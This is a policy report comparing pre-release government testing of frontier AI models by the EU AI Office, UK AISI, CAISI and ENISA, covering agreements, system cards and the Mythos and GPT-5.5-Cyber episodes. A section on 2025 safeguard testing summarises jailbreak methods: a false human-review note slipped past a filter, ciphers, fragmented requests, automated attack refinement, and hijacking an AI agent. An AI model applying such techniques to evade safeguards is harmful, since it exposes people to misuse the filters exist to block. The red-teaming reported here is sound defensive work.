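# Early access to frontier AI models: the EU AI Office compared with the British and American institutes

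## The three institutions and what early access means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. Some of them let government scientists examine a new model before customers can use it. The scientists look mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer systems or giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

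The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this testing under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Office is interested in the same models, but it is also a regulator, and its findings can lead to fines. Developers may hold their models back from it for that reason, but this is hard to check, partly because news reports use the word "access" for very different things and sometimes name the wrong European body.

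### A regulator, two testing institutes and a cybersecurity agency

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, the law that the Office now enforces. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. It put the Office inside the Commission's department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, and under that department's annual plan. The Office is therefore not a politically independent agency. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission. The Office's staff investigate and help prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them.

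The founding decision requires the Office both to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe and to investigate possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists its enforcement powers, which include evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures from developers, and applying sanctions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

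Counts of the people who do this work vary. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* gives 36 for the team that began enforcement. The figures may cover different groups of staff.

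The British government launched UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the institute's functions with those of the AI Office and finds considerable overlap. Both develop tests for general-purpose models and watch for unforeseen risks. Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office also supports and monitors the application of rules and investigates possible infringements. The brief lists model evaluation as "demonstrated" for UK AISI and "expected" for the AI Office. By March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none.

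The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" that aim to inform governments about risk and help the companies strengthen their systems.

CAISI also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and took the name CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements discussed here use the name CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice,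 and does not list regulation among its tasks.

The American centre is less securely established than the other two. In June 2026 it still had no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives was only then advancing a bill to put it into law. An Associated Press story of November 2026 puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The fuller Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, adds that the centre has no permanent director. Its lines of authority may also be shifting. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

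CAISI also cannot compel a developer to do anything. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a framework for early government access but explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory, but developers would give the models to the National Security Agency rather than CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

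When reporters write that "the EU" has access to a model, they often mean a fourth body, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to ENISA, the EU founded it by a regulation of 10 March 2004, two decades before the AI Office, and its present mandate comes from the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The European Union's directory lists it as a decentralised agency with 106 staff and its headquarters in Athens. ENISA's *What we do* describes its job as providing "independent, high quality technical advice and assistance" to member states and EU bodies. It does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so giving ENISA access to a model does not give the regulator access.

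### Five questions about access

A claim that a body "has access" to a model leaves at least five things open: when, who, which version, how deep and on what terms.

Timing matters most when comparing the EU AI Office with the two institutes. Pre-deployment access means access to a model for testing before its developer releases it to any customers, when the developer can still change the model, add protections or delay the launch. A restricted release goes only to selected partners and counts as neither general release nor pre-deployment testing. For example, in June 2026 the US government authorised Anthropic to make Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, available to more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). A body that received Mythos 5 that July would have had it before the general public but after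 those partners.

Official language is not always so strict. NIST describes evaluating models "before they are publicly available", which would include testing during a restricted release. The June executive order is stricter, with government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners.

Much of the confusion has come from the question of who receives the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) is about ENISA, which obtained Mythos 5 three months after its release to selected partners. The Next Web correctly identified ENISA in its headline but later in the article described the arrangement as a European regulator testing models. Headlines can also present an offer of access as access already granted. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI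 had offered access and that talks were under way.

What a tester can learn also depends on which version of the model it receives. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and these protections are called safeguards. A tester who asks a safeguarded model for help with a cyberattack may get a refusal and learn little about whether the model could have helped. NIST reports that developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. To find out how well the safeguards hold, a tester needs the version that customers will use. The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing.

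Depth concerns what a tester can see besides the model's answers. With the shallowest access, the tester types requests into the ordinary interface, as any customer would. A developer may also share internal documents, such as its own test results, or reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text a model writes before answering. Access to source code, the software behind the model, is deeper still. UK AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, which is well beyond what a customer sees. The AI Office does not necessarily have any source code, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that it has the legal power to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

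The terms of access determine who may use the findings and for what purpose. CAISI's agreements support voluntary product improvements and information sharing within government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By contrast, the AI Office's founding decision lists evaluations among the means of investigating possible infringements, so a test result can become evidence.

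Two kinds of access to a model can differ greatly. Suppose a developer called Halden has built a model, H4, and a national testing institute and a cybersecurity agency both announce that they "have access to H4".

| Question | Testing institute | Cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|
| When | Six weeks before any customer has H4 | Ten weeks after 40 chosen companies received it |
| Who receives it | Twelve evaluators with security clearance | Three analysts, none of whom works for the AI regulator |
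| Which version | Safeguards removed | The version the 40 companies use |
| How deep | Reasoning traces and Halden's internal test results | Ordinary interface, with a monthly limit on use |
| On what terms | Findings go to Halden and to ministers, for safety advice only | The agency may pass findings to any public authority |

Both announcements are true, but a headline saying "both governments have access" would hide the differences between them. The institute can find out the worst H4 can do while Halden still has time to act on the findings. The agency learns what 40 companies could already have learned. That may be enough for warning hospitals about weak software, but it is little help in judging whether H4 should be released at all.

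### Enforcement exposure

The last row of the table, enforcement exposure, is relevant to the developer's motives. It is the added risk of a sanction that a developer faces because of what a public body learns from access. It excludes the risk a developer already faces under the AI Act without giving anyone access, because employees and customers can report the developer. The Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

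A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If giving the regulator access raises the chance of such a fine from 1 percent to 3 percent, the developer's expected cost rises by 2 percent of €600 million, or €12 million. A corrective order that delays a product could cost more. Access can also reduce the expected cost when a tester finds a fault early enough for the developer to repair it before it does harm.

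Developers may also face some exposure when they give access to bodies other than the AI Office. UK AISI and CAISI cannot punish developers, but what they learn may reach parts of government that can, depending on the terms. The American government authorised the partial release of Mythos 5, so it has ways to put pressure on American developers beyond their voluntary agreements with CAISI. Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA supports DG CONNECT, the department that houses the AI Office. Whether ENISA's test results could reach the Office's investigators depends on the terms of its access.

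### Two dates

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began to apply on 2 August 2026. The gap comes from the Act's timetable, which is reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The whole Act applies from August 2026 unless a listed exception says otherwise. The list brings the chapter on general-purpose models forward by a year, except for the article on fines. The Commission's investigative powers are in another chapter that has no early date, so the default applies to them too, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* against widespread reports that they would start in 2025. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's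 *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

For twelve months, developers had duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce. Christoph describes the change at the end of that year as one from informal engagement to compulsion. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said that from August 2026 requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory". A developer that turned the AI Office down in the spring of 2026 therefore faced no legal penalty, much as it would have faced none for refusing UK AISI or CAISI. Fear of enforcement could still have been a motive for refusing, because the Office could have used in September what it learned in May.

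Three questions follow. What access did developers offer the AI Office, compared with what they gave the British and American institutes? If they offered less, was it because access could expose them to enforcement, or was there a more ordinary reason, such as technical capacity, security clearances or the fact that most of the companies are American? And when a developer offers nothing, what can the AI Office demand under European law, and how early?

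## What agreements and system cards show about testing before release

Developers' promises to let governments test their models before release go back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and companies would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, is more cautiously worded. In it, the participants agree that testing should happen both before and after deployment, but none of the companies present promises to give the British institute a model. Those companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

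Other accounts go further and do not quite match. In a statement to the UK Parliament that month, the government welcomed commitments from "companies in attendance" to allow pre-deployment testing. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give UK AISI pre-release access. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the commitments, so it is hard to say who later broke one.

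The EU took part in the summit too. The chair's statement says governments should ensure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and a footnote includes international organisations acting within their powers as "governments". On a strict reading, the EU would be responsible for Mistral's models, Britain for Google DeepMind's, and the United States for nearly all the rest. Governments would then share results, where they safely could, with the countries where a developer deploys its model. Those countries would also keep the right to protect their own citizens. The statement therefore gave the EU a stronger claim to other governments' results than to the models themselves. UK AISI now regularly tests American models, so Britain has much more access than a strict home-country rule would give it.

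In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before release. Only Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". UK AISI could not fine companies, so fear of a fine from the institute cannot explain the early delays in sharing models.

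By June 2024 Anthropic had found a way to implement testing before release. According to the model card quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on that model's launch, UK AISI tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with the American institute. The commentary suggests that the access was probably shallow, because Anthropic would likely have mentioned anything deeper.

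Access stayed uneven after that. Time magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, the only company that had cooperated early on, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without first giving UK AISI access. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, which must then have been after release.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the American institute, then called US AISI, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that under each agreement, a memorandum of understanding, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda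 as not legally binding. NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period and doesn't define a major model, so access depended a good deal on what each company chose to offer.

The agreements continued after the administration that negotiated them left office. The 2024 announcement described them as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump took office, the government renegotiated them to reflect, in NIST's words, "directives from the secretary of commerce and America's AI Action Plan". MeriTalk confirms that these were the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. NIST did not list the changed terms, but the stated purpose shifted from safety research "across a range of risk areas" towards national security and an understanding of international competition in AI. Testing before release remained part of the arrangement.

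On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. NIST's announcement does not mention Meta or Amazon, which had been at Bletchley. As with the earlier agreements, CAISI may test models before and after public release, often in versions with reduced safeguards. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

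By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST appears to count assessments from before and after release together, and it does not divide the total by stage or by developer. Even so, the evaluations of unreleased models are good evidence that developers do hand over models early. The total is not directly comparable with UK AISI's 16 models, because it dates from 14 months later and counts evaluations rather than models.

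### A voluntary preview for "covered" models

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the American government a second way to see models early. The order responded to models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners.

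Under the preview process described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a developer may submit a model to the government, which measures its hacking abilities with classified tests. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government a 30-day head start over other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the 30 days are a maximum and that a developer does not have to wait for them to run out.

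The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing this route, rather than CAISI. They need only consult NIST, CAISI's parent. The NSA sets the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Early access for the American government may therefore mean access for an intelligence agency.

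The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House then decided to keep it secret. She argues that the process had already been running for eight weeks on government pressure and on the companies' judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In that period the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before opening it more widely.

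Some critics doubt that the arrangement is still "voluntary". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they are in conflict with. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The order contains no penalty for a developer that withholds its model, but such pressure gives American developers a reason to cooperate with their own government that they lack with the AI Office.

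The secrecy also matters for Europe. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and one of Conner's open questions was whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could refuse the AI Office access for that reason, without considering fines.

### The joint tests of 2024

The fullest public account of what testers do with early access comes from two joint tests by US AISI and UK AISI in late 2024. The institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. These models are now several generations old and their scores are of historical interest, but later tests have come with less published detail on method.

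In both cases the institutes had the model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the testing process in the technical report on Sonnet. Staff first ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for technical faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the instructions and the test environment, ran the full set and wrote up the findings. For many tasks they turned the model into an agent by using software that passed its proposed commands to an isolated computer and returned the results, repeating this until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

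The testers compared each model with similar ones that were already available. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give these scores:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
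| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The score for o1 on the apprentice tasks is doubtful. NIST's summary gives 36 percent, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 percent, level with the best comparison model. The 45 percent on the public challenges also needs some care, because it counts a challenge as solved if o1 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On a single attempt, the average was 35 percent.

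US AISI tested Sonnet on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most of them, but with access to software tools it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested Sonnet on biology but published nothing about those tests.

The findings on Sonnet's safeguards were the least comfortable for Anthropic. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and they worked in most cases. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness. Anthropic received the findings before launch, and NIST mentions no resulting change to the model or its release date. The findings became public on 19 November, four weeks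 after the launch.

In both technical reports, the institutes decline to judge whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release", the question a regulator would care about most, and warn readers not to take the results as a sign either way.

The o1 exercise shows how much test results depend on the version testers receive. The institutes' version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff had to write workarounds and run the tests again. It also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. The results were therefore a poor guide to how well the public version would resist misuse, and they may have underestimated what o1 could do.

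People outside the two institutes also saw findings. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. So OpenAI accepted that several parts of the American government would see how its unreleased model performed.

### Safeguard testing in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were working with the developers for months at a time, and much of the work was on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025.

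The British part of the work with OpenAI began in May. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI tried to defeat the protections against biological misuse in two products before and around their launch: ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user and came out in July, and GPT-5, which followed in August. The access went far beyond an early copy of a model. UK AISI received:

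- prototypes of the safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- versions of the models without certain protections
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option to have some protections, and the system that bans suspicious accounts, switched off during tests

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many different harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The testers and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained the filters. Some flaws in the product's configuration let harmful material in or out without triggering any check.

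OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that, by the end of testing, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings along the way that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

CAISI worked on a different problem, the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after release. Its team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

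These are the best-documented fixes from government testing, and they came after customers had the product. They are evidence for continuing access, but only indirect evidence for early access, which gave the team a head start.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it places around a model to catch jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that this testing covered models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Testers could begin with an unprotected model, develop an attack, and refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could see the score a filter gave each message. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the safeguards' design and a record of known weaknesses.

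The testers got a request past an early filter simply by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left similar attacks open. Testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using the resulting jailbreak to strengthen its defences, and it did not specify how many of the weaknesses were found before a launch and how many after.

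Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative. Neither institute has published a comparably detailed report, but both broadly support the companies' accounts. The AI Security Institute said the in-depth access had benefited its evaluations, and NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", though it referred readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

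This work was valuable because developers were open about faults. A list of known weaknesses saves a friendly tester weeks of searching. But if a developer gives the same list to a body that can impose fines, the list could be used to show that the developer knew of a problem before launch. Developers may or may not have reasoned this way about the AI Office, but the 2025 accounts show how much they would have had to disclose to give it equivalent access.

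### Testers named in system cards and other accounts

Agreements show what a public body may receive. The usual place to learn whether it tested a particular model is the system card (some developers call it a model card), in which the developer reports how it and others tested the model.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names US AISI and UK AISI as joint pre-deployment testers of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 system card names the same two institutes but does not include their results. The companies' September 2025 accounts identify the testers of several later models.

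The evidence for two of the newest models comes from the press. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations. It also reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources.

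| Model | Public bodies named as testers before release | Source | EU body named as a tester before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | UK AISI | Model card, quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | UK AISI, US AISI | Model card, Anthropic | None |
| o1 (December 2024) | UK AISI, US AISI | System card, OpenAI | None |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | UK AISI, CAISI (safeguards) | Company account, Anthropic | None |
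| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | UK AISI (safeguards); CAISI had early access | Company account, OpenAI | None |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | UK AISI (safeguards) | Company account, OpenAI | None |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | UK AISI tested it, but the timing is unclear | Press, Ticong | None; ENISA received it three months after the restricted release |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI reportedly refused | Press, Ticong | None |

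The last column lists no European testers, but the evidence for this is stronger in some rows than in others. It is solid for the first three, because the AI Office had evaluated no models by March 2025. It is weaker for the three 2025 rows, which rely on posts about work with the American and British institutes, where a company would have had little reason to mention a European tester. The table also doesn't cover every system card. It omits those for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it doesn't show which public bodies they name.

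A system card that does not mention the AI Office is evidence that the Office did not test the model, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often developers would name the Office if it had. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the Office did or did not test a certain model. If developers would name the Office in four out of five cases where it had tested a model, a card without its name lowers the chance that it tested this one from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If confidentiality terms meant that developers named it in only one case out of five, the same card would lower the chance only to about 44 percent. Ten such cards would add little to one if a single confidentiality rule explained all the omissions.

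Developers' public documents may give an incomplete account of outside testing. OpenAI left the institutes' findings out of the o1 card. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic uses the word "including" before naming UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation METR as outside evaluators, so there may be others. CAISI has also evaluated unreleased models, which may never have a public card.

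Readers can also make the opposite mistake and infer outside scrutiny where there may have been none. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) uses the phrase "pre-deployment evaluations" for a set that includes tests it ran under its own safety policy, and a reader could take the phrase to mean government testing. Even a card that names an institute may omit which version the institute received, how long it had access, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

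System cards are weakest as evidence about refusals. A card would look the same whether the AI Office had asked for a model and been refused, had turned down an offer of access, or had never discussed access with the developer. Finding out what happened can take outside reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing, and months passed before a journalist established that UK AISI had not had access to the model before release.

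## What the public record shows about access for the EU

Most of the public evidence about the EU's access comes from Commission spokespeople answering journalists and from officials answering members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The rest comes from developers' announcements and from news reports that rely on unnamed sources. Nearly all of it concerns Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, which all have strong hacking abilities.

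### Meetings and documents before May 2026

The AI Office has held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The meetings are tied to the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for digital affairs, confirmed on 17 April 2026 that Anthropic had also told Commission officials about models that Europeans could not yet use. He said the code obliges Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026), which cites Reuters.

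The Office may also have received documents. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter give the Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must include any reports they have from outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Office may therefore have read about tests it did not run, possibly including some by UK AISI. This is an inference from the rules, as the Commission does not appear to have said which reports it holds or whether any covers Mythos.

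Officials were slow to say whether the AI Office had received a model. In mid-April, Commission spokespeople would not tell Politico (2026) whether the Office had access to Mythos, and ENISA would not say whether it had been in touch with Anthropic. LaCasse reported that Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, confirmed to Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May that the Office had held discussions with Anthropic and that these had not led to access.

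At the same hearing, Sioli said that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Since the Office had no access, this analysis probably rested on what Anthropic had published or told officials. That may be enough to judge that a model is dangerous, but not to check the developer's claims independently.

In her written reply to Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported, Virkkunen did not say whether developers had voluntarily given the Office other models before access became mandatory. For the Office's first nine months of work under the code, there is good evidence of meetings, indirect evidence of documents and no evidence of model access.

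### The Mythos launch

Anthropic introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026 as a restricted release. It gave a preview to roughly 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them find and repair weaknesses in their software. UK AISI also obtained access, according to The Star's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos* (2026), an AFP report, but no EU body did.

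It is less clear whether Anthropic refused the EU or the EU had not yet made a formal request. At a press briefing on 11 May, Regnier said that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos and that he could not yet speculate on access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

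Press accounts differ on when the Commission first sought access. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) cites Regnier as saying at a briefing that the Commission had tried for weeks to gain access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported on 28 May that officials were going to San Francisco to request it. Both could be right if the Commission raised the subject informally in April and made a formal request only at the end of May.

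The public record shows that Anthropic left EU bodies out of its first group of partners and made them no offer for about eight weeks. The date of the first request is not public. No public reply shows Anthropic turning down a request, so Schaefer's headline overstates the evidence.

### OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, two weeks after the company released the general model, GPT-5.5. A few days after the announcement, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's dealings with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access. Any EU body that accepted would have received both models later than OpenAI's first users.

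Regnier welcomed the offer on 11 May. Quartz (2026) quoted him as saying that access would let the Commission "follow deployment of the model very closely" and address security concerns. He was describing supervision of a product already in use rather than a test before release.

If the AI Office received GPT-5.5-Cyber, it would be the clearest known case of a developer giving a model to the regulator. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it planned to offer the Office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Quartz also named the Office among the intended recipients, alongside businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities. But Regnier said at the briefing that the EU had not decided who would get access, and mentioned ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as possible recipients.

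A day later Schaefer wrote that OpenAI "is sharing" GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office. This is the best evidence that the Office received a model, but it is not very strong, because Schaefer names nobody who confirmed a handover and Regnier had just said that talks would continue that week. Schaefer may have described an offer as though OpenAI had already carried it out. No later public statement appears to confirm a handover.

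In May, OpenAI named the Office as an intended recipient of GPT-5.5-Cyber, less than three months before the Office was due to gain its power to seek fines. The prospect of enforcement therefore did not stop every developer from offering the regulator a model. But OpenAI risked less than it would have before a launch, because selected outsiders were already using the model and could have reported its faults.

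### Pressure from Parliament

Parliament's internal market committee had invited Anthropic to the hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. The political groups Renew Europe and The Left criticised its absence, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Sioli reminded the committee of the powers that the Commission would gain on 2 August. Regnier promised that the Commission would then make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

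Also in May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, The Next Web reported. Parliament then debated the subject in full session on 19 May. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, said the EU should use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, wanted to turn ENISA into a task force on AI and cybersecurity. Virkkunen replied that existing law provided the tools to deal with the risks, and she promised a list of actions within weeks, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

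The MEPs were worried about attacks on hospitals, banks and other services, so ENISA was the natural body for their letter to ask for. If Anthropic preferred to deal with ENISA, some European politicians had already made that choice easy, which complicates any claim that developers chose ENISA to avoid the regulator.

Anthropic did attend a second hearing, on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Greenberg welcomed "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

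### From an offer to working access

Commission officials met Anthropic's executives in San Francisco on 28 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend. The same day, Regnier confirmed on the record that there had been several productive meetings and welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access".

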